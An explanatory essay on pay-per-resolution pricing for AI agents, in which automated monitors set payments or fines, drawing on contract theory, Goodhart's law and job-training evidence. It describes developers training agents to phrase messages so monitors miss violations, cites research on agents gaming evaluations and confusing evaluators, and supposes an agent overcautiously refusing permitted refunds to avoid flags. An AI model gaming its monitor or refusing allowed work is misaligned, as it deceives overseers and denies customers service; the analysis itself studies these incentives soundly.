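# What happens when AI developers' money depends on automated compliance monitors

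## Payments and penalties set by an automated monitor

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps, such as answering a complaint and issuing a refund, or writing code and testing it. Companies that sell agents have mostly charged as other software companies do, by the number of employees with an account or by how much the buyer uses the product, but a growing number now charge by result. An agent can hold thousands of conversations a day, too many for anyone to read, so the seller often uses a second program to determine whether a result occurred and bills the buyer accordingly. Researchers have proposed using software in the same way to set fines when agents break rules.

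Either arrangement gives the seller a reason to care about what the checking software reports, which may not be the same as a reason to do the job well. Governments have paid contractors for measured results for decades, and how those contractors responded is some of the best evidence of what to expect.

As an example, a shoe shop puts an agent on its website. The *developer* is the company that builds or trains the agent and gains or loses money depending on the agent's measured conduct. The *operator* is the company that deploys the agent, here the shop. One company can be both. A shopper writes in about a parcel that never came.

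1. The agent exchanges messages with the shopper, looks up the order and issues a refund. The system keeps a log of all this.
2. A *monitor*, meaning software that reads records of an agent's work, goes through the log and returns a verdict such as "resolved" or "not resolved". Some monitors return a score, or a *flag*: a report that the agent broke a rule, for instance by promising a refund that the shop's policy forbids. A flag may be right or wrong.
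3. A billing system looks up what the verdict is worth. "Resolved" adds a line to the shop's invoice. Under a penalty scheme, a flag would add a charge to the developer's account.

The two companies have a *mechanical rule* if the monitor's output determines a payment or penalty with no human decision in between. People still write the rule, and people may hear a complaint about the invoice afterwards, but nobody looks at the case before the money is paid.

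### Zendesk's verification rule

Zendesk sells customer-service software, including AI agents, and its help pages are detailed enough to trace the steps from a conversation to the bill. Here, Zendesk is the developer and the shoe shop, as a subscriber, is the operator.

Under the tiers that Zendesk introduced on 18 May 2026, a conversation that a human employee has to finish is an "assisted escalation" and costs the shop nothing. If the agent answers and 72 hours pass without a follow-up from the shopper, such as a request for clarification, a comment on the answer or a request for a human, a large language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent resolved the request satisfactorily. The conversation becomes a "verified resolution" if it passes and a "contained resolution" if it fails. Only verified resolutions count against the shop's allowance, the number of resolutions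 credited to its account.

The check therefore relies only on the transcript and on the shopper not writing back, so it can miss what happens outside the conversation. If the agent writes that a refund is on its way and the refund then fails, the transcript still looks like a success. The shopper may have no reason to write back in time, because refunds can take longer than three days to reach a bank account. Zendesk publishes no error rate for the check alongside these terms, so it is unclear how often this happens.

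Zendesk (2025) announced that from 1 January 2026 it would automatically bill subscribers on multi-year and certain other contracts for resolutions above their allowance. For those subscribers, each verified resolution is deducted from a balance or, once the balance is used up, added to the bill. Subscribers can check the count afterwards in a table that Zendesk (2026) added in May 2026, which shows which tickets were counted, what kind of automation handled each one and when. A Zendesk marketing page says that human review sometimes supplements the AI check, but the billing terms describe only the language model, so the ordinary case fits the definition of a mechanical rule. Zendesk also has an obvious conflict of interest, because it runs the check that determines its own income.

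The same update changed a number that operators use to judge how well the agent is doing. The automated resolution rate used to be verified resolutions divided by all conversations. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the company now adds contained resolutions to the top of the fraction:

- before 18 May 2026: verified ÷ (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified) × 100
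- since then: (contained + verified) ÷ (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified) × 100

"Unassisted" conversations are those in which the agent did nothing beyond small talk or system replies. Suppose the shoe shop has 1,000 conversations in a month: 100 unassisted, 300 escalated, 200 contained and 400 verified. The old formula gives a rate of 40% and the new one 60%, though the agent has done the same work and the shop pays for 400 resolutions either way. Zendesk was open about the change, telling subscribers to expect the rise and re-mapping up to two years of old conversations to keep the series consistent. But the headline rate now includes the 200 contained conversations, which failed the company's own check, so an operator who looks only at that rate will have a higher opinion of the agent than one who looks at the bill.

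### Salesforce's two-dollar resolution

Salesforce, whose main business is software for managing customer relationships, announced a customer-service agent called Help Agent on 25 June 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment* (2026) reported that day. The price is a flat $2 per resolution. Prasad Raje, a senior vice president at the company, explained the test for a resolution to Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A session counts, and Salesforce charges for it, when it meets all of these conditions:

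- the user and the agent have exchanged at least two turns of messages;
- the user's last feedback is not explicitly negative;
- the session ends without the user going to a human, or the last feedback is explicitly positive.

Salesforce's test doesn't use a language model to judge the quality of the answer. Raje called the test deterministic, and on this description anyone with the transcript and the feedback could recompute the bill. The drawback is that Salesforce also treats an inquiry as resolved, and charges $2, if the user says nothing more, doesn't ask for a person and lets the session time out (after two hours for messages, ten minutes for voice). Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje answered that Salesforce cannot see why a person leaves or what they do next. Zendesk would wait three days and then have a language model review the same conversation,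 and the model might well classify it as contained, which is free. A language model can also misread a transcript, and the operator would then have to dispute a judgement, whereas Salesforce's customers can check the charge against fixed rules.

When an operator raises a dispute, Salesforce offers session counts and full transcripts to verify that it applied the rules correctly. This check also covers only whether the session met the conditions, not whether the shopper got help.

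Even a short checklist can be unclear about when a charge applies. Salesforce promised in its launch statement not to charge when a customer asks for a human, but Raje's last condition, read literally, would allow a charge for a session that went to a human if the user's final feedback was positive. *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*, a trade article drawing on an interview with Raje and a colleague, advises buyers to specify in the contract what counts as a resolution and who measures it, because people game a metric once money depends on it. The article also describes variants for some industries in which the operator pays per login or per member for unlimited resolutions, so the verdict on a single conversation doesn't affect the payment.

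### How far pay-on-success pricing has spread

On 30 August 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI, too, had in recent months begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as customer-support conversations (summarized in *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*). The claim rests on one person with direct knowledge, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment, according to the Chinese-language summary in 机器之心Pro's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026). About a week later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed at an investor conference that the company was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes (Hu, 2026, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*). These accounts don't specify who or what decides that a task is complete, so it is unclear whether a mechanical rule determines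 what OpenAI's customers pay.

Chang (2026), in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*, reports that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted in July that corporate technology teams would turn to outcome-based pricing within twelve months. Taylor has an interest in that shift, since Taylor's other company, Sierra, already sells agents on those terms. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a 2026 survey of companies building AI products by the investment firm ICONIQ, in which 23% used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research names Oracle, HubSpot and Pegasystems as other sellers using this pricing and expects haggling over definitions.

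Pay-on-success terms appeal to buyers partly because the developer bears the cost of failure. If an agent works for an hour and fails, the developer still pays for the computing power it used. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom priced its agent, Fin, at $0.99 per resolution while expecting each one to cost $1.21 to deliver, and reached healthy margins only later.

Some outcome pricing does not follow the mechanical rule, however. Salesforce also negotiates custom contracts that tie its fee to the extra sales an agent brings in or the costs it saves. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, has described the aim as charging $2 because the agent earned the customer $20 or $40. Logs don't record how much the agent earned the customer. 机器之心Pro points out that if sales rise 20% in the three months after an agent arrives, some of the rise may be due to a new product, an advertising campaign or the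 season. Unless the parties have fixed a formula in advance, they have to negotiate how much of the gain to credit to the agent before anyone gets paid. The mechanical rule fits best where the contract defines success as something software can read off a record, which helps explain why it was used early in customer service.

### Payments, penalties, thresholds and rates

Zendesk and Salesforce both use payments, which the developer earns when the monitor returns a good verdict. A penalty takes money away when the monitor returns a flag. If the monitor catches everything, paying $2 for each success is equivalent to paying $2 for every conversation and taking back $2 for each failure. But a developer has every reason to complain about a missed success, because it loses a payment, and every reason to keep quiet about a missed violation, because it avoids a fine and no one else knows. Penalties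 can also far exceed the price of the job, while a developer paid only for successes loses at most its fee and the cost of the attempt.

The other choice is between a rate and a threshold. Under a rate, the developer earns the same price *p* for each good verdict, so *n* good verdicts earn *p* × *n*. Under a threshold, the developer earns a lump sum *B* if the share of good verdicts reaches some level *t*, and nothing extra otherwise. Suppose the shoe shop has 1,000 conversations a month. At $2 per resolution, the 700th resolution earns $2. With a $500 bonus for reaching 70% instead, the 700th earns $500 and the 701st earns nothing. Zendesk's terms are close to a rate, except that resolutions within the allowance draw down a balance before they produce any new charge.

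Mechanical payments are already in commercial use. Mechanical penalties on developers for what their agents do have so far only been proposed, including an insurance toll set by a monitor's output. The published terms of Zendesk and Salesforce provide for no fine or insurance payout when a monitor reports a violation, so the worst outcome for the developer is that it earns nothing. The closest commercial arrangement is a guarantee from Cognition, which makes a coding agent. According to 机器之心Pro, Cognition promises business customers up to $10 million in credits if the engineering work it delivers is worth less than they paid. This resembles a threshold penalty, but it comes as credit rather than cash, and the value of the work seems more likely to be negotiated than set by a monitor.

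### Arrangements that resemble a mechanical rule

Developers can also lose money over an agent's conduct in older ways, such as lawsuits. If the agent cancels the wrong order and ruins a wedding, the customer may sue, but must prove the harm and who caused it before a court awards anything. Logs and flags may serve as evidence, but the developer can owe a large sum for harm that the monitor never flagged, and owes nothing for a flag if no one was harmed. A mechanical rule reverses both outcomes, so the developer pays for the harmless flag and not for the harm the monitor missed.

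A regulator's fine is closer to a penalty set by a monitor, since a regulator can impose it for a breach that hurt nobody. But an official decides what to inspect, how to read the evidence and whether to punish. This freedom is called *discretion*, and the official keeps it even if a monitor's flag first drew their attention.

Monitoring can also take place without any money depending on its output. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, on post-market monitoring, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and to evaluate whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. High-risk systems are broadly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, or built into regulated products such as lifts. The logs and even the software could be the same as those used to calculate a pay-per-resolution bill. After a bad result, the provider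 must investigate the problem and may have to fix or report it. An authority may eventually impose a fine, but Article 72 does not tie a payment or penalty to the monitoring result itself.

The EU has also delayed the Article 72 duty. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, now gives 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside the regulated products of Annex I. Article 72 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it starts on those dates. For machinery, the Commission must instead write the Article 72 requirements into the EU's machinery regulation,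 as the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains.

### Outcome-based public contracts

The closest thing to a long track record comes from government *outcome-based contracts*, which pay for measured results rather than work done or hours spent. An employment service, for example, might earn its fee when a jobseeker is in work six months later, however many interviews it arranged. Some advocates use the term more broadly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results* defines such contracts by the alignment of incentives, management and measurement with the same public goal, and treats the pricing model as secondary. Its version relies on officials to interpret the figures, meet the contractor regularly and revise the target if it proves wrong, whereas a mechanical rule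 removes those officials from the payment decision.

The paper's main case study shows why governments want to pay for results and why doing so is hard. In 2020 the US Social Security Administration hired Verizon to replace its telephone system, under a contract full of technical specifications and milestones. The new system went live on the agency's national number in December 2023, performed badly, and was removed from that number by August 2024, at a cost of more than $160 million. The agency still paid the rest of the $125 million contract. It might have had some leverage if payment had depended on whether callers got help. However, its wait-time figures were unreliable, because its method of counting callbacks shortened the reported wait without necessarily getting anyone help sooner. The paper does not allege that anyone did this on purpose, but if a contractor's fee had depended on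 the reported wait, counting callbacks that way would have earned the contractor more money.

*Gaming* means raising the measured result in ways that do not serve the purpose of the measure. It comes in three main kinds:

- Metric manipulation is changing what is reported, when or on what evidence, without improving the conduct reported on.
- Case selection, also known as creaming or cream-skimming, is choosing which cases to take on because they are likely to score well.
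- Parking is accepting a case but doing little for it because it is unlikely to earn a payment.

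## How a price on the monitor's output changes a developer's choices

Gaming the monitor takes work, so how much of it a developer does depends on what a better reading is worth. Economists analyse such choices with the principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) but cannot see everything the agent does. In the basic version, described in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), the principal announces a payment for each outcome, and the agent picks the action that leaves it best off after its own costs. Here the operator is the principal and the developer is the agent, so "agent" means a company, not an AI agent.

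Dütting and colleagues suggest that paying for an AI marketing agent by profit or audience engagement, rather than by the amount of text it processes, would align incentives. Unlike profit, which the brand wants in itself, engagement is only a sign that a campaign is working. Much of the theory concerns what happens when a contract pays for a sign of the result instead of the result itself.

### The expected penalty

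The standard account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. People break a rule, on this account, when they expect to be better off for it. If *Y* is the gain from the offence, *f* the punishment in money and *p* the probability of conviction, the offender's expected utility is

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* converts money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about the average result, the offence pays if *Y* is larger than *p* × *f*, the expected penalty.

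Suppose the developer of the shoe shop's agent saves 30 cents per conversation by skipping an identity check. With a $2 fine and a 10% *detection probability* (the chance that a given violation is caught), the expected penalty is 20 cents, so skipping the check pays. If the shop doubles either the fine or the detection probability, the expected penalty rises to 40 cents and skipping the check loses money. To deter the developer, the fine must be more than the saving divided by the detection probability, which is $3 at the original 10%.

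The two changes have the same effect only on a developer that is indifferent to risk. A developer that dislikes risk responds more to a larger fine, and one that likes risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in US states in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. But catching people requires police, judges and juries, while a fine only transfers money. So if offenders are neutral or averse to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and fine them heavily. That argument is weaker for an automated monitor, because checking one more log costs very little.

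Becker's offender takes *p*, the probability of being caught, as given because it depends on public spending on police and courts. A developer under a mechanical rule can change *p*, for instance by training its agent to use phrasing the monitor misses. The developer can therefore avoid a fine either by committing fewer violations or by making them harder to detect, and a larger fine increases the incentive to do both.

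### Work with several parts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. (A teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further in 1989 and gave pupils answers to a statewide test.) The paper's model allows for both effects, because pay influences how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

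In the teaching version, the school can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. It pays a fixed wage plus *α* for each unit of measured result. If the teacher does at least some of both kinds of work, the best *α* is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how much harder one task gets with more effort on the other. The denominator accounts for risk, where *r* is how much the teacher dislikes risk and *σ*² is the noise in the test.

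With no noise and *B*₁ equal to 10, the school should pay the full 10 if the tasks don't interfere with each other (*C*₁₂ = 0). If *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half, the best rate drops to 6 when *B*₂ is 8 and to zero when *B*₂ is 20, even though the test is perfectly accurate. Economists call such tasks substitutes, meaning that effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. With complements, effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other, and the school should pay more for test results than it otherwise would.

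The paper's first proposition describes an extreme case of this. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous or attentive to detail, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. For a fixed fee, the builder will do a certain amount of work and divide it as the homeowner wishes, because the builder's burden depends only on the total effort. Any bonus for punctuality would shift all of that effort to punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus.

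Few jobs are that extreme, but the theory fits some patterns in real contracts. Fast-food franchisees, who own their business and so lose money if they let it deteriorate, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Among electronics firms, difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted the use of an in-house sales force, for which the theory predicts lower commissions. But Holmstrom and Milgrom were explaining patterns that others had already found, and other explanations may fit them too. They acknowledge, for example, that builders' contracts may lack punctuality bonuses because homeowners keep changing the design.

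### Measures that differ from the goal

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studies contracts that pay for something other than the payer's actual goal. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result, even if the hired party is indifferent to risk. How well they work depends on whether the actions that improve the measure also improve the goal. A monitor's verdicts could closely match real conduct today and still be a poor basis for payment if the easiest way to improve the verdicts doesn't improve the conduct.

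Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply these ideas to the training of AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among many qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. A parameter *λ*, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than goals the agent has internalised. The agent gives an unmeasured quality only (1 − *λ*) of the weight its designer would give it, which is a fifth of that weight when *λ* = 0.8. This result is about the agent rather than the company, but a developer that trains its agent on the same monitor verdicts that determine the developer's income would build this distortion into the agent.

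Wang and Huang also prove that coverage gets worse as agents gain tools, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each interacting pair. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 20 tools at least 210.

They further argue that a single overall score makes matters worse because the agent can then improve in only one direction. That doesn't follow, because if the score weighted every quality exactly as the buyer does, improving it would be just what the buyer wants. A single verdict such as "resolved" is a problem when its weights differ from the buyer's.

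### A worked example: care and gaming

Suppose the shoe shop's agent would break a rule 100 times in 1,000 tasks if its developer did nothing about it. The developer can spend effort on care, *e*, such as testing the agent before each update, or on gaming, *g*, such as training the agent to word its messages so that the monitor passes them. Care reduces both violations and flags, while gaming reduces only flags:

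- real violations = 100 − 2*e*
- flags = 100 − 2*e* − 3*g*

Each kind of effort costs half its square in dollars, so the first units are cheap and later ones dearer. The shop charges a fine of *F* dollars per flag. The developer chooses *e* and *g* to make its total bill as small as possible:

*F* × (100 − 2*e* − 3*g*) + *e*²/2 + *g*²/2

One more unit of care saves 2*F* in fines and costs about *e*, so the developer adds care until *e* = 2*F*. By the same reasoning, it adds gaming until *g* = 3*F*. The table gives the results for two fines, two monitors and two assumptions about costs.

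| Monitor | Cost of care and gaming | Fine | Care | Gaming | Flags | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | separate | $4 | 8 | 12 | 48 | 84 |
| original | separate | $6 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 76 |
| harder to game | separate | $6 | 12 | 6 | 70 | 76 |
| original | one budget | $6 | 0 | 18 | 46 | 100 |
| harder to game | one budget | $6 | 12 | 0 | 76 | 76 |

When the shop raises the fine from $4 to $6, flags fall by more than half, from 48 to 22, but violations fall by less than a tenth, from 84 to 76. The larger fine leads the developer to increase spending on both care, now $72, and gaming, now $162. Someone who saw only the flags would greatly overestimate the improvement, and under the one-budget assumption, explained below, there is no improvement.

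If the shop improves the monitor so that each unit of gaming hides one flag instead of three, flags jump from 22 to 58 at once. They then climb to 70 as the developer gives up the gaming that no longer pays. Violations stay at 76 throughout, because the return on care hasn't changed. The shop's record is much more accurate and the developer wastes less money. But going by the flags, the agent seems to have become three times worse, so a manager who is judged on the flag rate might well regret the upgrade.

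These results assume that care and gaming have separate costs. If the same engineers do both, the cost may depend on the total, (*e* + *g*)²/2. An hour of gaming then costs as much as an hour of care but removes three flags instead of two, so the developer only games. Raising the fine from $4 to $6 cuts flags from 64 to 46 but leaves violations at 100. Improving the monitor now does change conduct. If an hour of gaming removes only one flag, the developer switches entirely to care, and at the $6 fine violations fall from 100 to 76 while flags rise from 46 to 76.

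Real developers are presumably somewhere in between. Adding a term *k* × *e* × *g* to the separate costs makes each activity raise the cost of the other. With *k* at one half and a $6 fine, violations are 92. Once *k* reaches two thirds, the developer stops taking care altogether, well before the two kinds of effort are fully interchangeable.

The example also shows how large the fine should be. We assume each violation does $10 of harm and measure the net benefit as the harm avoided minus what the developer spends on care and gaming. Fines cancel out because one company pays them to the other.

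- With a monitor nobody can game, the best fine is $10. Violations fall to 60 and the net gain is $200.
- With the monitor that is harder to game, the best fine is $8. Violations fall to 68 and the gain is $160.
- With the original monitor, the best fine is about $3.08. Violations fall only to about 88 and the gain is about $62.

Each of these monitors returns 60 flags at its best fine, so the shop can't tell from the flag count which of the three situations it is in. If it charged the full $10 under the original monitor, the developer would work until no flags were left. About 69 violations would remain, and the two companies together would be about $77 worse off than with no fine. Once a fine is high enough to eliminate all flags, raising it further has no effect.

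### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, describes this problem in general terms. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the original wording, in which an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this version and Marilyn Strathern with spreading it.

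In a paper on evaluating social programmes, the social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should track (Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*). This warning, now called Campbell's law, covers damage to the work itself as well as the loss of information described by Goodhart's law. Teachers who drop creative thinking to drill for a test are an example of that damage. In the worked example with separate costs, the flag count becomes misleading, but the agent's conduct still improves slightly.

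Neither law predicts how bad the problem will be, but formal models can, given assumptions about costs. Hennessy and Goodhart consider people who can alter the data used in a prediction formula, such as a credit score. If the cost of altering an item rises with the square of the change, people alter it in proportion to its weight in the formula. For the same reason, the developer's gaming of the monitor rises in proportion to the fine.

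Their model also covers a statistician who knows the costs of manipulation and corrects for it. The shoe shop could likewise work out that gaming hides 54 flags at a $6 fine and charge the developer for 76 violations instead of 22. But the developer would keep gaming, because each hidden flag still saves it $6 whatever fixed amount the shop adds to the bill. The count would be accurate, but the developer would still waste effort trying to distort it. The shop would also need to know the developer's costs. If some developers can game the monitor more easily than others, a single correction will overcharge some and undercharge others.

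Scores can mislead even if nobody games them. Suppose an operator compares hundreds of agents and picks the one with the best score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as the true quality plus a discrepancy. Across all the agents the two may be closely correlated, but the winner may owe its place mostly to the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi ask what happens to expected quality as the required score rises without limit, and distinguish these outcomes:

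- **No Goodhart effect:** the score stays informative and quality goes to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the score becomes useless for comparing the top scorers with each other, but quality still goes to its maximum.
- **Weak:** quality stops short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** quality falls to its minimum.

The benign case arises when quality and discrepancy both follow a bell curve and quality varies more. If quality has four times the variance and the two are uncorrelated, each extra point of score comes with about 0.8 more points of quality. The strong case arises in one example where the discrepancy is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest where quality is low. The popular wording is therefore too sweeping, since pursuing a measure can keep producing good results long after the measure has stopped distinguishing among the best performers. However, these results concern selection,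 and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave out deliberate manipulation of the score, which a developer paid by the score has a reason to attempt.

Wang and Huang distinguish two kinds of behaviour by AI agents. In the "Goodhart regime", the agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluation covers. In the "Campbell regime", it also makes the evaluation less effective by producing work that is harder to assess. They conjecture that agents move from the first to the second above some level of capability because, as agents become more capable, they gain less from extra effort on the task and more from extra effort on confusing the evaluator. If so, a more capable agent could for a while give its user worse results. They offer only a partial argument for the threshold, and it rests on stronger assumptions than their proofs do.

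### Reputation, intrinsic motives and false flags

So far the developer has considered only fines and costs. Suppose that each real violation also costs it *m* dollars, because customers leave or because its staff dislike doing harm. Care then rises to 2 × (*F* + *m*), while gaming stays at 3*F*. If the costs are separate, a $4 fine with *m* = 3 reduces violations to 72, which is fewer than with a $6 fine alone, and there is less gaming.

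In the one-budget case, however, raising the fine can increase violations. A unit of care is now worth 2 × (*F* + *m*) to the developer and a unit of gaming is worth 3*F*, so the developer chooses care only while the fine is below 2*m*. With *m* = 3, a $5 fine leads the developer to choose only care, and there are 68 violations, all of them flagged. At $7 the developer switches entirely to gaming, and flags fall to 37 while violations rise to 100. This happens because the higher fine outweighs a motive that was already leading the developer to take care. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed fee for the builder rests on similar logic.

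Reputation works like *m* only if customers learn about violations independently of the monitor. If they judge the developer by its published flag rate, the developer loses some business with each flag, in addition to paying the fine. This is equivalent to a larger *F*, and it encourages the developer to game the monitor as well as to take care. An operator who looks only at a headline resolution rate puts the developer in this position.

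A long relationship can discourage gaming, because the operator can then base part of the developer's pay on its own judgement of the work. Promises to pay this way are hard to enforce in court, so each side keeps its word mainly to preserve future business. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, find that better objective measures can strengthen or weaken such arrangements. They can make the relationship more valuable, which makes it safer to rely on judgement, but they can also give the paying party such a good alternative that it has little to lose by breaking its word. A precise monitor might therefore weaken the informal arrangements that would otherwise discourage gaming.

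The operator could also look for a developer with a high *m*. *Misaligned agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) studies the corresponding choice for firms hiring managers and concludes that they do best to hire people who already care about the poorly measured parts of the job. The firm can then offer strong incentives on the well-measured parts without managers neglecting the rest. In the one-budget example, a developer with *m* = 5 wouldn't turn to gaming until fines exceeded $10. But *m* doesn't appear in any log, and every developer has an interest in appearing to have a high one.

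The example also leaves out false flags. If they occur at random, they add a cost that the developer can't avoid and will probably recover by raising its price. If the developer can avoid them by making the agent overcautious, a larger fine will also lead to more overcaution. The shoe shop's agent might start refusing refunds that the policy allows, because a refusal never triggers the flag for improper refunds.

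## Metric manipulation, or changing the report without changing conduct

A developer that wants a better reading from a monitor, without improving its agent, can change several things:

- The date: it records successful conversations at once and leaves doubtful ones open until the next month.
- The definition: it stops counting conversations that shoppers abandon as failures.
- The value: it edits the log, reports 70% when the record shows 65%, or names a different model from the one it deployed.
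- The evidence: it submits 100 conversations for checking instead of 1,000.

In each case shoppers get the same service as before. Some of the most detailed evidence on how organisations manipulate metrics, and on the consequences, concerns dates.

### Exit dates at US job-training centres

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, more than 620 local centres in the United States trained disadvantaged people for work. The Department of Labor wanted training to raise people's earnings above what they would have earned anyway, but measuring that reliably takes an experiment. According to Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, one such experiment covered 16 centres, took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million. The department routinely relied on quicker measures. The most important was the employment rate at exit, the share of people leaving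 the programme that year who had a job on the day they left.

Centres that beat their target for the year received extra budget. Courty and Marschke (2011) report in *The JTPA Incentive System* that in 1987 the average award was about 7% of a centre's budget and the largest was 57%. A centre could spend up to 30% of its award on staff pay.

Centres had some choice over whom to admit, but they also had a choice that involved no trainee at all, which was when to record an exit. Under an earlier programme, some had kept people on their books for two or three years after last contact, because an unemployed trainee who never officially left never counted as a failure. The department therefore required centres under JTPA to close the case of anyone who had received no services for 90 days. That still left a window, and the way to get the highest score from it was simple:

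1. If the trainee has a job on the last day of training, close the case that day, before they can lose it.
2. If not, wait, and close the case on the day they find one.
3. If they still have no job on day 90, close the case because the rule requires it.

On average, centres timed official exits in a way that raised their reported employment rate. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Courty and Marschke compared the end of each person's training with the official exit, using data from the experiment at 16 training centres that followed about 20,000 people in the late 1980s. The employment rate at exit was 58.3%, but it would have been 47.0% if centres had recorded everyone on the last day of training. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since training may have helped some people who found work a few weeks later.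 But the flexible date let centres count both people who had a job at the start of the reporting window and people who found one later, while any fixed date would also have recorded some people as unemployed because they had lost their jobs.

The yearly target gave centres a further reason to move dates. Suppose a centre's target is 64%, and by the last day of the year it has recorded 200 exits, 136 of them into jobs. It also has 20 people who finished training in the past 90 days and are still unemployed. Its rate is 68%, but closing all 20 cases would reduce it to 61.8%. If *N* is the number of exits so far, *N*ₑ the number into jobs and *S* the target, the number of unsuccessful cases the centre can close without falling below the target is

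*N*ₑ ÷ *S* − *N*

This comes to 12.5, so the centre closes 12 cases and carries the other eight into the next year. If 144 of the 200 had found jobs, it could close all 20 and still beat the target. If only 120 had, it would already have missed this year's award, so it should also close all 20 to keep the failures from hurting its chances next year.

Much as this reasoning predicts, centres closed unemployed trainees' cases sooner at the end of the year when the centres were well above or well below their targets. It is hard to see how this could have helped trainees. A flat payment for each person in work would remove most of the incentive to do this, because an unsuccessful case would earn nothing in either year.

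Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that moving exit dates took resources away from training. The centres that timed exits most had the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less. They suggest that staff spent time watching the caseload that they would otherwise have spent on training. If moving dates had changed only the records, it might have been harmless, since a payer who knew that every centre had added 11 points could have raised every target by 11 points.

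The comparison between centres is fairly weak evidence, because there were only 16 and a badly run centre might both train people poorly and watch its numbers closely. Bad management does not explain the June results as easily, because it presumably lasts all year.

In 1990 the department switched to measures of employment and earnings over the three months after exit, which made the exact exit date matter less. Courty and Marschke then surveyed staff at the experimental sites. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said that case managers had begun tracking people until the follow-up date. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances in those months, or pressed employers to keep people on. All of them stopped contact after the third month. Someone who keeps a job for three months has gained something, so this isn't purely metric manipulation. But because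 the help stopped on the measurement date, it was probably meant at least partly to improve the measured results.

### A test based on correlation

Researchers could see both the real and the recorded end of training, which made the exit dates easier to study than most manipulation. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes an indirect method for harder cases. It estimates the correlation between the measure and the true goal before and after the payer starts using the measure. If the correlation falls, the measure is distorted.

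Before money depends on a score, nobody has much reason to work on the score itself, so differences in scores mostly reflect differences in performance and some noise. Once money depends on it, organisations also raise their scores in ways that don't advance the goal, some more than others. Courty and Marschke applied the test to JTPA's follow-up measures and found evidence of this distortion.

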